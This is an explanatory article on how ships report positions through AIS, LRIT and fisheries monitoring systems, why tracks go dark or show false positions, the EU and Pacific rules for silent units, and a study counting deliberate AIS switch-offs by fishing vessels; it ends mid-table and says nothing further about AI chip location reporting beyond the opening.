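# Ship Tracking, Vessels That Go Dark, and Location Reporting for AI Chips

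## How ships report their positions

Ship tracking means following vessels at sea, mostly through the positions they report. The main source is the Automatic Identification System (AIS), shipboard radio equipment that openly broadcasts a vessel's identity, position, course and speed. Coastguards, port authorities, commodity traders and journalists all use the data. Some crews switch the equipment off, lawfully or not, and some broadcast a false position, so analysts spend much of their time on tracks that stop, jump or make no sense. Governments that control the export of advanced AI chips have begun to face a similar problem, since several proposals would require checking where an exported chip is, often through signals from the chip itself.

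### Why AIS exists and who has to carry it

AIS was developed to help ships avoid collisions. Radar shows the officer on watch an unnamed echo, and the officer has to work out the ship's course from successive echoes. AIS supplies the name, course and speed directly, so the officer can call the other ship by radio and ask what its crew intends. The technical standard is *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), published by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio. It lists the primary uses as safety between ships, reporting to shore and vessel traffic services (the shore stations that organise traffic near ports). AIS is open because two ships on converging courses have usually had no dealings with each other, and each crew needs to read the other's message without a key.

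Regulation V/19 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, requires ships to carry AIS. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) administers the treaty. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, the rule covers ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on other voyages, and passenger ships of any size. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight.) The rule took full effect at the end of 2004. IMO's *Amendments to Chapters IV and V, and the Appendix* (2026) will let ships replace AIS with a successor, the VHF data exchange system. The amendments keep the tonnage limits and should enter into force on 1 January 2028, unless enough governments object.

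Many vessels fall outside this rule. It does not apply to warships or other government ships on non-commercial service. Each flag state (the country that registers a ship) decides how far the rule applies to fishing vessels and may exempt certain other ships. Small cargo boats and yachts fall below the thresholds. A vessel that never appears on AIS may therefore have broken no rule. Many vessels outside the rule carry AIS anyway, by choice or under national law, often in a cheaper version called Class B rather than the Class A version that satisfies SOLAS. Many fishing vessels also report by satellite to a fisheries authority, through a vessel monitoring system (VMS) that the public cannot see.

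IMO did not plan for a public tracking service. In December 2004, the month the carriage rule took full effect, its Maritime Safety Committee condemned publishing AIS data on the web as a danger to ships and ports and urged governments to discourage it, but the number of websites doing so still grew.

### What a ship transmits, and how often

A standard position report holds 168 bits of data. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which searches AIS data for signs of falsified satellite navigation, lists the main contents: an identity number, the navigation status (under way, at anchor and so on), speed and course over the ground, latitude and longitude from a satellite navigation receiver, and a time stamp. The time stamp gives only the second within the minute, so the recipient must supply the hour and the date. This is one reason a delayed copy of an old report can pass for a new one.

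The ship broadcasts its name, type and dimensions separately, every six minutes, along with voyage details such as destination, expected arrival and draught. Crews type the voyage details by hand, and the entries are inconsistent. In February 2026 the EU's member states, the European Commission and six shipping bodies asked IMO to tidy up these fields, in *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use of shipborne automatic identification systems* (2026). Of 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam, only 37% gave the port by its standard code, and the rest used more than 30 other versions. Such variation can occur without fraud, so an odd destination is weak evidence of anything.

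The interval between position reports depends on what the ship is doing, because the position of a fast or turning ship goes out of date sooner. ITU sets these intervals for Class A:

| Condition of the ship | Interval between position reports |
|---|---|
| At anchor or moored, at 3 knots or less | 3 minutes |
| At anchor or moored, but moving faster than 3 knots | 10 seconds |
| Under way at up to 14 knots | 10 seconds |
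| The same, while changing course | 3⅓ seconds |
| Under way at 14 to 23 knots | 6 seconds |
| The same, while changing course | 2 seconds |
| Faster than 23 knots | 2 seconds |

Class B units typically report every 30 seconds when moving at ordinary speeds and every three minutes when nearly still.

A Class A ship under way sends at least 360 position reports an hour. If none arrive for an hour, a single cause has probably affected all of them, because so many messages are unlikely to be lost separately by chance. An anchored ship sends only 20 reports an hour, so an hour without any is weaker evidence of a single cause.

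### How ships share the channel

These messages all travel on two VHF radio channels, and two nearby ships that transmit on the same channel at once can interfere with each other. ITU's standard avoids this without a central controller by dividing each minute into 2,250 slots of about 26.7 milliseconds, each long enough for one position report. Every unit keeps time by a common clock, normally taken from satellite navigation.

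When a crew switches a unit on, the unit first monitors the channels for one minute and maps the slots that other stations have reserved before picking its own. A ship that reports every ten seconds needs six slots a minute, spaced 2,250 / 6 = 375 slots apart. Around each of these nominal slots, the unit searches a window one fifth as wide as the spacing, or 75 slots (two seconds). It normally finds at least four candidates and chooses one at random. It keeps that slot for three to seven minutes, announcing the reservation in its messages so that other units can avoid it, and then moves to another.

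The two channels together offer 4,500 slots a minute, enough for 750 ships at six reports a minute if no slot went unused and the ships sent nothing else. In crowded waters, units deliberately reuse slots that other stations hold. The standard also treats any slot as free if the station that reserved it is more than 120 nautical miles (222 km) away. This does little harm on the water, because ships that far apart are normally out of each other's radio range.

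### Why a message can go out and never arrive

VHF signals travel in nearly straight lines, so reception ends a little beyond the horizon. Two ships with antennas 25 metres above the sea should be able to receive each other's signals at about 40 km. A coastal station on a 225-metre hill might receive the same ship at about 80 km. Farther out, or off a coast with no station, only a satellite can pick up the message.

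A satellite 600 km up has a line of sight to a circle of sea more than 5,000 km across. This wide view is an advantage for tracking an isolated ship in mid-ocean, but it causes problems when other ships are in view, because the slot scheme only works among ships within radio range of one another. The satellite's view takes in more than a hundred circles with a radius of 120 nautical miles, and the units in each circle choose their slots without regard to those in the others. Two ships 1,000 km apart can properly use the same slot, and both messages then reach the satellite together.

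Distance causes further overlap. Each slot leaves a margin of about 1.5 milliseconds for the signal's travel time. A signal from the edge of the satellite's view arrives about 7 milliseconds later than one from directly below, so it runs into the next slot. When messages overlap, ITU expects a receiver to decode most of those that are ten times as powerful as another on the same channel. Near the surface, the stronger signal usually comes from the closer ship, which is the one that matters for a collision. In orbit, signals from hundreds of ships can arrive with roughly the same strength, so the satellite can't rely on one being strong enough to decode.

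Satellite reception tends to be worst where there are the most ships. To address this, the ITU specified an additional message that ships send every three minutes on two separate channels reserved for satellites, but older units don't send it. Coverage is also intermittent because a satellite in low orbit passes over a given ship in less than 15 minutes, and the ship may then have to wait for the next one.

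The system does not repair these losses. Receivers use the checksum in each message to detect damage, and they drop damaged messages. They do not acknowledge position reports, so the crew cannot tell whether anyone ashore received them.

Transmission power also affects how far away a ship can be detected. US Coast Guard guidance gives 12.5 watts for a Class A broadcast, but the ITU standard also provides a 1-watt setting. At that setting, nearby ships may still pick up the signal while more distant receivers lose it. The simpler Class B units use about 2 watts and transmit only when they detect a free slot. A shore authority can also order them by radio to stop transmitting. Small craft in a busy strait may therefore drop off the screen even when the protocol is working as intended.

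### Two identity numbers

The number in a position report is easy to confuse with the IMO number, which belongs to the hull. The IMO number consists of the letters IMO and seven digits, and IMO introduced it in 1987, partly to make fraud harder. It stays the same for the ship's whole life, even if the flag, name or owner changes. According to the trade site Maritime Cyprus, it can't be reassigned to another ship after the first leaves service. The current rules (IMO, 2025) require passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage and cargo ships of at least 300 to have the number and mark it permanently on the ship. Fishing vessels can have one voluntarily, including some as short as 12 metres.

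The Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI) belongs to the ship's radio station. It has nine digits, and the first three show which country's administration has jurisdiction over the ship. Under ITU's *Assignment and use of identities in the maritime mobile service* (2026), a ship that changes flag should get a new MMSI, and an administration may consider giving the old one to another ship after two years or more. A ship can therefore have several MMSIs over its life, including ones that other ships used before.

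Position reports identify a ship only by its MMSI. Class A units send the IMO number in a separate message every six minutes, and Class B units don't send it, so tracking services have to match the two numbers themselves. The IMO number is permanent in the register and on the hull, but in an AIS message it is whatever number somebody entered into the equipment.

A ship's MMSI has to change when its flag does, so somebody must be able to reprogram it. The US Coast Guard's *Notice to Manufacturers of Marine VHF Radios* cites a requirement that a manufacturer, dealer or service agent be able to delete the stored number so that a new one can be entered. The ITU's standard for the simpler Class B AIS units says that the user should not be able to change the MMSI once it is set. These restrictions prevent accidental and casual changes but do little against someone with the right software or a cooperative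 dealer.

### A report is only the ship's own statement

An AIS receiver cannot confirm who sent a message. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) notes that nothing authenticates the MMSI field, and that any transceiver or ordinary software-defined radio can send well-formed reports under any MMSI. The checksum only detects errors caused by noise, and a forger's equipment can calculate a valid one. A shore station also receives the latitude and longitude with no signature and no proof that they came from a working navigation receiver aboard the ship identified in the message.

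*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* examines a remedy that ignores the digital content and looks at the radio signal. Every transmitter has small analogue imperfections that a forger does not control, so a shore station that has recorded a ship before can test whether the same hardware is transmitting now. This could expose a ship using another's number, but not one that reports a false position using its own radio and number.

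A crew may also report a false position unknowingly. AIS takes its coordinates from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, and an outsider can jam those signals or transmit counterfeit ones. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) measured the use of counterfeit signals worldwide by looking for impossible or anomalous motion in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, and grouped the cases into persistent hotspots. The paper's term for transmitting counterfeit signals is GPS spoofing. It is clearer to reserve "spoofing" for a false position or identity that someone broadcasts over AIS, and to call the outsider's act GNSS interference, so that crews who are victims of interference aren't confused with crews suspected of deception.

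### When a master may switch AIS off

SOLAS requires ships to keep AIS in operation at all times, except where international agreements, rules or standards protect navigational information. The better-known exception is in resolution A.1106(29), a set of guidelines that IMO's Assembly adopted in 2015 and that SOLAS requires ships to take into account. Under these guidelines, AIS should always be on when a ship is under way or at anchor, but a master who believes that this might compromise the ship's safety or security may switch it off. Pirates, for example, can buy a receiver and pick up the ship's AIS signals.

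Under the resolution, a master who switches off AIS should always record the action and the reason in the ship's logbook, and should restart AIS once the danger has gone. In an area with a mandatory reporting system, the master should also tell the authority, unless doing so would add to the danger. The master does not need permission in advance. ITU's 2026 standard lists a "silent" mode, in which a unit receives messages but transmits none, and its note on the mode cites the IMO resolution.

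When a ship lawfully stops reporting its position, the reason is recorded in a logbook on the bridge, where an analyst cannot read it. Regulators, charterers and insurers can ask for the explanation afterwards, and some impose consequences for unexplained gaps.

### The system that reports only to governments

Many of the same ships also carry a much less public system, Long-Range Identification and Tracking (LRIT), which IMO created in 2006 by amending SOLAS. Its main purpose, according to *Vessel tracking globally (LRIT)* from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), is to let a government identify and locate a ship off its coast early enough to judge the security risk. Ships report to a data centre their flag state has chosen, and the data goes only to governments and rescue services entitled to it. Ships normally report every six hours, according to IMO's *Long-range identification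 and tracking (LRIT)*, and a ship making 12 knots covers 72 nautical miles in that time.

IMO's *Performance standards and functional requirements for the long-range identification and tracking* (2022) sets technical rules that differ from those of AIS in more important ways than the reporting interval. The rules exclude non-secure broadcasting. An authority ashore can shorten the interval to 15 minutes or request a position at any moment, and the equipment responds without any action by the crew. The ship's message contains a position, a time and an identifier for the equipment. The service provider and the data centre add the IMO number, the MMSI and the ship's name, so nobody on board types them in. When a ship stops transmitting, the data centre has to notify the ship's flag state and the government receiving the data.

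Under LRIT, a ship in dry dock or laid up for a long period may report only once a day or stop reporting temporarily. SOLAS also lets a master switch the equipment off in exceptional circumstances, provided the master records it in the log and informs the flag state. LRIT positions come from satellite navigation, so GNSS interference can corrupt them as it does AIS positions. Unlike AIS, LRIT involves a party ashore that expects the next report and can request one.

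### Four causes of a missing or wrong track

An AIS gap is a period in which analysts receive no AIS messages from a vessel, whatever the reason. Three different causes can produce a gap, and a fourth produces a continuous but incorrect track.

When reception is lost, the ship is transmitting normally but its messages do not get through, because of range, overlapping signals, an absent satellite or a broken station ashore. Other traffic is usually the best clue. If nearby ships disappeared at the same time, or if most ships lose contact in that area, the fault probably lies with the receivers. A ship reappearing about where its last speed and course would have put it is consistent with lost reception, but also with a short deliberate silence.

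The power supply, the antenna or the unit itself can fail, and a failure usually affects one ship while its neighbours remain visible. SOLAS requires the equipment to be tested every year, but it can break between tests. Interference can look like equipment failure. If the satellite navigation receiver in a simpler Class B unit stops working, the unit is supposed to stop its routine reports. Jamming by an outsider could therefore stop a yacht's reports while a tanker beside it keeps transmitting.

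Disabling means that someone deliberately switched the transponder off. The signal loss looks the same as one caused by a failed transponder, so analysts have to infer disabling from circumstances, such as good reception in the area, a silence that begins and ends at convenient places, or repeated silences of this kind. With thousands of tracks, they can estimate statistically how many gaps are deliberate. Even a firm finding of disabling doesn't establish the motive, since a master might switch off the transponder to avoid pirates or to hide a cargo.

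False positions leave no gap in a ship's track. The track may jump across land or show a speed no ship could reach, or it may look normal. The crew may have falsified the positions, or GNSS interference may have corrupted them, and ordinary faults can look like either. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring* (2026), which used about 966 million messages from Korean coastal waters, lists several such faults, including delayed retransmission of old messages, temporary sensor faults, and two transmitters sharing one MMSI, which makes a single ship appear to jump back and forth between them. The paper's method checks whether many vessels are disturbed together, because interference over an area should affect neighbouring ships at the same time, whereas a faulty receiver or a dishonest crew affects only one. This test works poorly where there are few ships, and it cannot detect a carefully forged,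 plausible route. A crew can also switch off its own unit while a transmitter elsewhere sends reports under the ship's MMSI, which makes the voyage appear unbroken.

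## Fisheries vessel monitoring systems

A vessel monitoring system (VMS) uses a satellite navigation position, as AIS does, but the skipper is required to report it to a fisheries authority, which knows when the next report is due. Governments use VMS to enforce quotas, licences and closed areas, which are hard to police without knowing where a boat has been. When a unit stops reporting at sea, the authority has missed a report it was entitled to, whatever the cause, and the rules set out steps for both the skipper and the authority.

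### From the unit to the monitoring centre

Vessel monitoring begins with a tracking unit that a government or regional body has approved. eCFR's *Vessel Monitoring System Type-Approval* (2020), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the American procedure. A manufacturer lends the National Marine Fisheries Service two working units for at least 90 days and pays for testing, which may include trials at sea. The unit must report its position to within 100 metres, raise an alarm on board when it malfunctions, and store 1,000 positions, or about six weeks of hourly reports, in memory that survives a power cut. Authorised users ashore can remotely set the reporting interval to between five minutes and 24 hours.

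A commercial satellite service carries the reports to the agency's Office of Law Enforcement, which can follow vessels in close to real time, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020). Some newer units use mobile phone networks near the coast. On ten days out of eleven, at least 90% of the day's reports must arrive within 15 minutes of leaving the unit.

An American unit must also send a specially marked report when its antenna is disconnected, when it loses the navigation signal, and when it powers up or down. These reports help explain gaps in tracking, whereas with AIS an analyst has to infer the cause from the surrounding traffic. The reports don't fully identify the cause, however. An antenna may be disconnected because a plug corroded or because a crewman removed it, and a navigation signal may be lost because of outside jamming or a metal bucket placed over the receiver.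 A unit that loses its satellite link can't report the loss until the link is back.

The US rules require encryption, along with safeguards against false positions and altered identities "to the extent possible". The crew's display terminal must not affect the position reports. These measures make it much harder for a stranger with a radio to impersonate a boat, which is easy on AIS. They do not protect against a false navigation signal, because the unit will encrypt and send the wrong position.

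The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), through which governments manage tuna and other migratory fish across much of the Pacific, has a partial check for false GPS positions. Under its *Standards, Specifications and Procedures (SSP) for the Fishing Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026), a draft update of its technical rules, GPS positions from units on the Argos satellite system are compared with Argos's own estimate of the transmitter's location. A false GPS signal would not by itself change Argos's estimate. The check covers only some vessels because most of the fleet uses other satellite services.

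The same standards require a physical lock on each unit's processor. EU law relies more on the master's duties. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/2196 forbids the master to override the unit, cut its power, obstruct its antenna, alter its data or use it to send false positions. On vessels of 12 metres or more, the unit must be fixed to the boat.

A master may switch off the vessel's tracking unit in port after notifying the authorities. When the unit comes back on, its first position must be within 500 metres of its last one. This would expose a boat that switched off in one harbour and reappeared in another. The authority still needs patrols, port inspections or other sensors to catch a boat that leaves with the unit off and returns to the same berth.

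Position reports go to a national fisheries monitoring centre, which every EU member state must run, alone or jointly with others. The centre's software must process positions around the clock. The centre must also be able to poll any vessel, by requesting the unit's current position instead of waiting for the next scheduled report. A shore station can also request a position from an AIS unit, but only within VHF range. Polling by satellite, as in LRIT, reaches vessels far out at sea.

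### Who must report, and how often

The EU's basic law is Regulation 1224/2009, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2842* (2023) amended heavily. Every EU fishing vessel now needs a tracking device, though boats under 12 metres may carry a portable one, which can work over a mobile network. Until the end of 2029, a member state may exempt boats under 9 metres that never spend more than 24 hours at sea and face no restrictions in any protected area where they work. To qualify, these boats must also either stay inside the coastal baseline or use only passive gear, such as pots and set nets, within six nautical miles of it. An older exemption for some boats of 12 to 15 metres ended on 10 January 2026, according to the Irish regulator SFPA.

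The reporting interval will shorten in 2027:

| Where an EU vessel is | Longest interval now | From 10 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing in a restricted area or within 5 nautical miles of one | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Fishing beyond territorial waters, away from restricted areas | 2 hours | 30 minutes, or 60 if the flag state allows it |
| Elsewhere | 2 hours | 30 minutes |

These intervals are much longer than the ten seconds between AIS reports from a ship under way. They suit fisheries enforcement because a patrol officer needs to know whether a trawler spent the night inside a closed area, not whether it is about to collide with another ship. But a boat moving at eight knots covers 16 nautical miles in two hours, enough to cross the corner of a small closed area between reports. To reduce this gap, EU units must be able to record a position every ten minutes, even though they transmit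 less often. Some older devices are exempt.

WCPFC's rules cover the high seas, and each coastal state sets the rules for its own waters. Vessels fishing for migratory stocks beyond their national waters must carry an approved unit that can report hourly. They must keep reporting from when they enter the high seas of the Commission's area until they leave. A vessel whose unit cannot answer a poll must either report at least hourly or carry a radio, satellite phone or similar link through which the Commission's staff can reach it directly.

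The United States has no single reporting interval or vessel size limit for vessel monitoring systems. Subpart Q of the fisheries regulations covers the equipment, and separate rules for each fishery set who must carry it and how often it reports. For example, eCFR's *Vessel monitoring system* requires vessels with a US permit for the Antarctic fishery to keep an approved unit installed and continuously operating.

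### A unit falls silent

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, sets out the steps that follow when a vessel stops reporting its position. Suppose a 20-metre trawler from one EU country is fishing in another's waters, well away from any restricted area, and reports every two hours. Its tracking unit fails just after the 06:00 report.

At 08:00 the next report does not arrive. If the centre has set an automatic alert, an officer sees it and can poll the unit. A reply would suggest that only the scheduled message was lost. If there is no reply, the officer knows little more than before, and the regulation does not yet require the centre to do anything. On the trawler, the unit should be showing an error. Once the master notices it, he or she must send the vessel's position by some other means at least every four hours. A master who sees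 the error at 08:10 must therefore send the first manual position by 12:10.

If the master doesn't notice that the reports have stopped, the centre might not have to act until 18:00, when it has received no data for 12 hours and missed six reports. It must then contact the master without delay, or the vessel's operator if it can't reach the master. Because the last known position was in another country's waters, it must also tell that country's centre. The master has four hours from receiving the message to send the first manual position, so it might come as late as 22:00. At eight knots, the trawler could have travelled 128 nautical miles since its last automatic report.

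The coastal state may notice missing positions before the flag state does. If its own patrol or sensors detect a vessel from another EU country whose positions are not arriving, it has to notify the flag state's centre and, where possible, the vessel's master.

The trawler may go on fishing as long as its master keeps sending manual reports. A master who misses one must either send it immediately or return to port for checks and repairs. (A non-EU vessel must send the position or leave EU waters.) Once in port, the trawler may not sail again until the flag state's authorities confirm that the unit is fully working. They can let it leave earlier to have the unit repaired or replaced or, in exceptional cases, if that repair is delayed. If the centre loses contact with the same vessel more than three times in a calendar year, the flag state must check the unit thoroughly and investigate whether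 anyone has tampered with it.

The 12-hour limit looks generous, and it will look more so after July 2027. With reports due every 30 minutes, 24 in a row could fail to arrive before the law required a centre to call the boat. Centres can call sooner, so the speed of the response will depend on staffing and how each centre sets its alerts.

WCPFC's procedure starts sooner and runs much longer. After two missed positions in a row, the Commission's secretariat tries to restore the connection. If it cannot, it notifies the flag state, which directs the master to report manually every six hours. The vessel can continue like this for 30 days. In exceptional circumstances, such as a satellite fault or an engine breakdown that keeps the boat from reaching port, the flag state may add another 15 days with reports every four hours. After that, the flag state must order the vessel to stop fishing, stow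 its gear and return to port. The procedure is lenient partly because a tuna boat on the high seas may be many days from a repair yard.

Manual fallbacks of this kind are common. The UK text *General conditions for access to waters and resources* keeps the four-hour interval from the former EU rule. An older US rule for Pacific tuna boats, reproduced by vLex, allowed up to eight hours between substitute reports.

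Manual reports are the weak point in all these regimes. The master supplies the coordinates, and no seal or encryption ties them to a navigation receiver. EU and Pacific databases both label manual positions to distinguish them from automatic ones. While manual reporting continues, the authority has little more than the crew's own statement, as it would with AIS. Authorities can sometimes check that statement later against stored data. EU units keep recording when transmission fails and send the backlog once the link returns, so the recorded track could reveal false positions that a master entered during a communications fault. This check is impossible if the unit had no power, because it would have recorded no positions.

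### How often the chain breaks, and where

Many gaps in vessel tracking data originate on shore. In August 2025 England's Marine Management Organisation confirmed that Succorfish, a supplier of tracking units for small boats, was no longer forwarding its customers' positions, according to *I-VMS licence condition requirements for under-12 metre fishing vessels registered in England* (2026). A boat could therefore be at sea with its Succorfish unit switched on and still be missing from the authority's data. The same guidance describes a more routine cause of gaps, in which boats lose mobile coverage in some areas and their units store the positions and send them later. EU law explicitly allows for this, and does not treat the unit on a boat under 12 metres as having failed merely because the boat is out of range.

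WCPFC's *Commission VMS Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs)* (2026), in a draft update, directs staff to check for possible faults before suspecting a crew. Staff first read any explanation from the flag state, such as that the vessel is in port with its unit powered down or is outside the Commission's area. They then check whether the unit is still reporting to the flag state's national system. If it is, the hardware works, and the fault must lie in the registration details, the satellite provider or the data feed. This test is stronger than any available for an ordinary AIS gap, because two recipients expect reports from the same unit.

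Reliable data on failure rates are hard to find. WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Commission Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026) reports 92% timeliness for 2025 and early 2026, against a requirement that positions arrive within 90 minutes. That figure reflects faults ashore as well as at sea. In July 2025, for example, a technical problem delayed data processing and performance dipped, though no data were lost.

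The number of boats that fell back on manual reports is a more useful clue. The online version of WCPFC's report lists 196 vessels from eight flags with manual positions in 2025 and 2026, including 58 from the Philippines and 47 from China. The system tracked about 2,100 vessels in 2025, so very roughly one in eleven needed the fallback at some point. The share of vessels with a gap in tracking is probably higher, because the list includes only those whose flag states sent in positions to fill one. WCPFC complains of delays in dealing with vessels that stop reporting and of poorly formatted manual data.

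A vessel's absence from the system is even harder to interpret. In May 2026, 1,850 vessels were reporting, or about 58% of those with an active authorisation to fish in the area. Many of the rest may not have fished there. Japan declared that 355 of its vessels fished beyond national waters in 2025, while the system tracked 313. According to the report, such differences may come from reporting gaps, but also from the fact that the Commission's system covers only some countries' waters.

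Inspection of the units is patchy. Of the 1,503 vessels that fished beyond their national waters in 2025, 392 have had no audit report since 2011. Among the vessels that sent manual reports, 24 have units not audited since 2016. An authority worried about tampering would want to open those 24 units first, since each has already been linked to a gap.

### Proving a violation

Tampering is difficult to prove because a cut cable and a worn one can cause the same loss of signal. VMS rules reduce the need to prove it by requiring a master who knows the unit has failed to report manually. An authority can then establish a breach by showing that no report came, without showing who damaged the unit or why. For harder cases, the US rules also require manufacturers to provide technical and expert support when the government goes to court.

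The consequences of a violation depend heavily on the flag state. WCPFC's standards require member governments to apply penalties severe enough to deter violations, but set no amounts. A master who refuses to let an inspector examine the unit may be ordered straight to port, and if the master ignores the order, the vessel can lose its authorisation to fish. If an inspector finds a fault, the operator has 30 days to fix it and must report positions every four hours in the meantime. In the EU, member states run a points system for serious fisheries infringements in general, and a licence holder who collects enough points loses the licence temporarily or permanently.

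Enforcement records from the Pacific document suspected offences more often than proven ones. During a three-week operation in May 2026, authorities checked more than 200 boats, carried out 61 inspections and apprehended two vessels, according to Atuna's *WCPO ‘Operation Tui Moana’ Identifies Two IUU Boats* (2026). The suspected offences included failure to report by VMS, along with unauthorised refuelling and transfers of catch at sea. Failure to report probably counts most when it is alleged alongside other offences.

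Most of the VMS cases in WCPFC's compliance system concern reporting problems, and they often end with no infraction found. This may be because most reporting gaps are technical, which would fit the long list of faults ashore. It may also be because the flag state investigates its own vessel, and a government with a large distant-water fleet has some reason to accept a convenient explanation. Outsiders can't tell which is true from the closure rate alone, and they rarely see the vessel tracks that might help.

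### Who may see the data

An EU flag state must keep vessel positions for at least three years and ensure they are used only for official purposes, including science. When a vessel enters another member state's waters, its positions are sent automatically to that state's monitoring centre. Recognised scientific bodies may get access, though governments should first consider whether data without names would be enough. In the United States, releasing protected information to anyone other than authorised recipients requires written approval from the agency or whoever submitted the information.

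Each government sees only part of WCPFC's vessel tracking data. A flag state sees its own vessels, and a coastal state sees vessels in its national waters if it has asked for the Commission's system to cover them. A coastal state can also get access to data for the high seas up to 100 nautical miles beyond its waters. Governments have to apply for much of the other data, and WCPFC (2026) counted 122 approved requests for non-public data in 2025, about 10% fewer than the year before.

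The main reason for keeping VMS data secret is commercial. A skipper who has spent years finding a productive fishing ground doesn't want rivals to learn where it is. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) notes that competitors cannot receive VMS messages, and suggests that some US trawlers off Alaska switch off AIS to hide good grounds while the authorities still follow them by VMS. Another reason is to keep vessels' positions from pirates. Confidentiality also helps the authority, because a skipper who trusts it to keep the track private has less reason to tamper with the VMS unit.

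Publishing VMS data would help governments that can't see it. Welch and colleagues thought it unlikely that local authorities off Argentina and West Africa have VMS positions for the foreign fleets that fish just outside their waters. Those fleets may be visible to their own governments while a nearby coastguard sees only a gap in AIS. With published data, the coastguard or a buyer of the catch could tell whether a boat that has stopped broadcasting AIS is still reporting its position through VMS. Outsiders could also check whether flag states close their cases for good reasons.

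Publishing positions after a delay would partly address both arguments. A track from several months ago is of little use to a pirate but still shows whether a boat entered a closed area. The delay does less to protect a skipper whose best fishing ground is in the same place every season, and it makes the data too old for a patrol to use. To direct patrols, a coastal state needs live access to the positions of vessels near its waters, which governments can arrange among themselves without showing the data to competitors.

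## Counting transponder switch-offs in the world's fishing fleet

A fisheries authority can count missing VMS reports because it knows when each one is due. Outsiders must rely on AIS, and in mid-ocean many AIS messages never reach a receiver even when the ship's equipment is working. In *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies*, Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) considered it critical to distinguish deliberate disabling from technical causes of a gap, because disabling is a useful sign of risk.

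Welch and colleagues published the first worldwide count of switch-offs by fishing vessels in 2022. Some of the team work at Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks fishing fleets through AIS, and the study used its record of more than 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019. Global Fishing Watch still uses the study's method to label gaps, so the method's strengths and faults also affect the work of campaigners and researchers who use its data on "disabling".

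### Four tests for a deliberate gap

A gap counts as a suspected switch-off only if it meets four criteria. It must begin more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in an area where satellites are predicted to receive more than 10 positions per vessel per day, and it must last at least 12 hours. Satellites must also have received at least 14 positions from that vessel in the 12 hours before the gap. Global Fishing Watch's *Gaps*, the technical documentation for the data, explains most of these limits.

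The distance limit addresses gaps that arise between the coverage of shore receivers and satellites. More than 99% of the messages that Global Fishing Watch gets from shore stations come from within 50 nautical miles (93 km) of land. A boat heading out to sea leaves that coverage, and if it then enters crowded water where satellite reception is poor, it disappears from the data with its transponder still on. A boat heading home can drop out of satellite reception as it approaches land, then switch off its transponder at the quay. The resulting gap can last several months, nearly all of which the boat spent tied up.

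To apply the reception limit, Welch and colleagues divided the sea into one-degree squares and calculated how many messages a day satellites had received from the average vessel in each. They then interpolated these figures onto a finer grid, with separate maps for Class A units and the weaker Class B units. The limit of ten positions a day is low, but they found that raising it did not change which version of the final rule worked best.

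The 12-hour minimum comes from the satellites' orbits. The number overhead varies widely from hour to hour, and a single satellite of the usual type takes about half a day to cover the same place again. A gap of five or six hours in a boat's signals may only be due to poor satellite coverage.

A map of average reception cannot show whether one boat has a bad antenna, so the last test uses the boat's own record. If satellites received 14 of its positions in the previous 12 hours, its equipment was working and satellites could pick up its signal. That is a rate of 28 positions a day, nearly three times the minimum that the map requires of the area, although a Class A unit under way sends at least 4,320 reports in 12 hours.

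Suppose a longliner is 180 nautical miles off Peru, in an area with good reception. Satellites pick up 20 of its positions between midnight and noon, then nothing until 5 a.m. the next day. That 17-hour gap counts as a suspected switch-off. It would not count if the satellites had picked up only nine positions before noon, or if the boat had reappeared at 11 p.m., after only 11 hours.

### How often the tests are right

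Welch and colleagues chose the 14-position rule by testing various minimum numbers of positions over various periods before a gap. They compared the results with a labelled set of disabling events from exactEarth, a satellite operator whose data they had not used for the main count.

The chosen version had a precision of 0.86, meaning that 86% of the gaps it flagged carried the disabling label. Its false-positive rate was 3.72%, meaning that it wrongly flagged that share of the gaps without the label. The chance that a flagged gap was a false alarm was higher, at 14% on this test, and it would be higher still in a region where switch-offs were rarer.

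The team ranked the candidate rules by a measure called F0.5, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of labelled switch-offs that a rule catches:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

This formula gives precision more weight than recall, so a rule that misses some switch-offs can beat one that wrongly flags too many boats. The winning rule scored 0.739. With a precision of 0.86, that score implies a recall of about 0.47, so the rule seems to have missed around half of the switch-offs in the test set.

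If the same rates held for the whole data set, about 7,800 of the flagged events would be mistakes, but the true number of switch-offs among the gaps the rule examined would be closer to 100,000 than to the published 55,000. This rough calculation suggests that the method is more useful for finding examples than for measuring a total.

The scores also measure agreement with exactEarth's labels, so any mistake in the labels becomes a mistake in the scores.

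The four tests are weakest at ruling out equipment failure. A transponder that works all morning and then blows a fuse passes all of them, so they can't distinguish it from one that someone switched off.

### What the count found

The tests flagged 55,368 events from 5,269 MMSIs under 101 flags, or about ten events per MMSI. Boats sometimes change or share an MMSI, so the number of boats may differ slightly. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in the waters studied had at least one event. The events covered between 3.2% and 6.0% of the time that fishing vessels spent at sea there, or up to 4.9 million hours.

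The range is wide because of the long gaps. The team estimated where each boat went during a gap in two ways. One method drew a straight line between the last position before the gap and the first one after it, and the other spread the time over the places the boat could plausibly have reached. The two methods agreed well for gaps under two weeks but diverged for longer ones. A boat that stops transmitting for a month might have fished throughout or gone home for a refit. The lower figure therefore limits gaps to two weeks, while the upper one counts every gap in full. More than half of the upper total comes from gaps longer than two weeks, which are the most uncertain.

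| Gear or flag | Share of activity hidden | Days hidden (rounded) | Suspected switch-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna purse seines | 10.7–20.6% | 19,900–44,700 | 8,620 |
| Squid jiggers | 5.0–7.2% | 25,600–39,500 | 16,021 |
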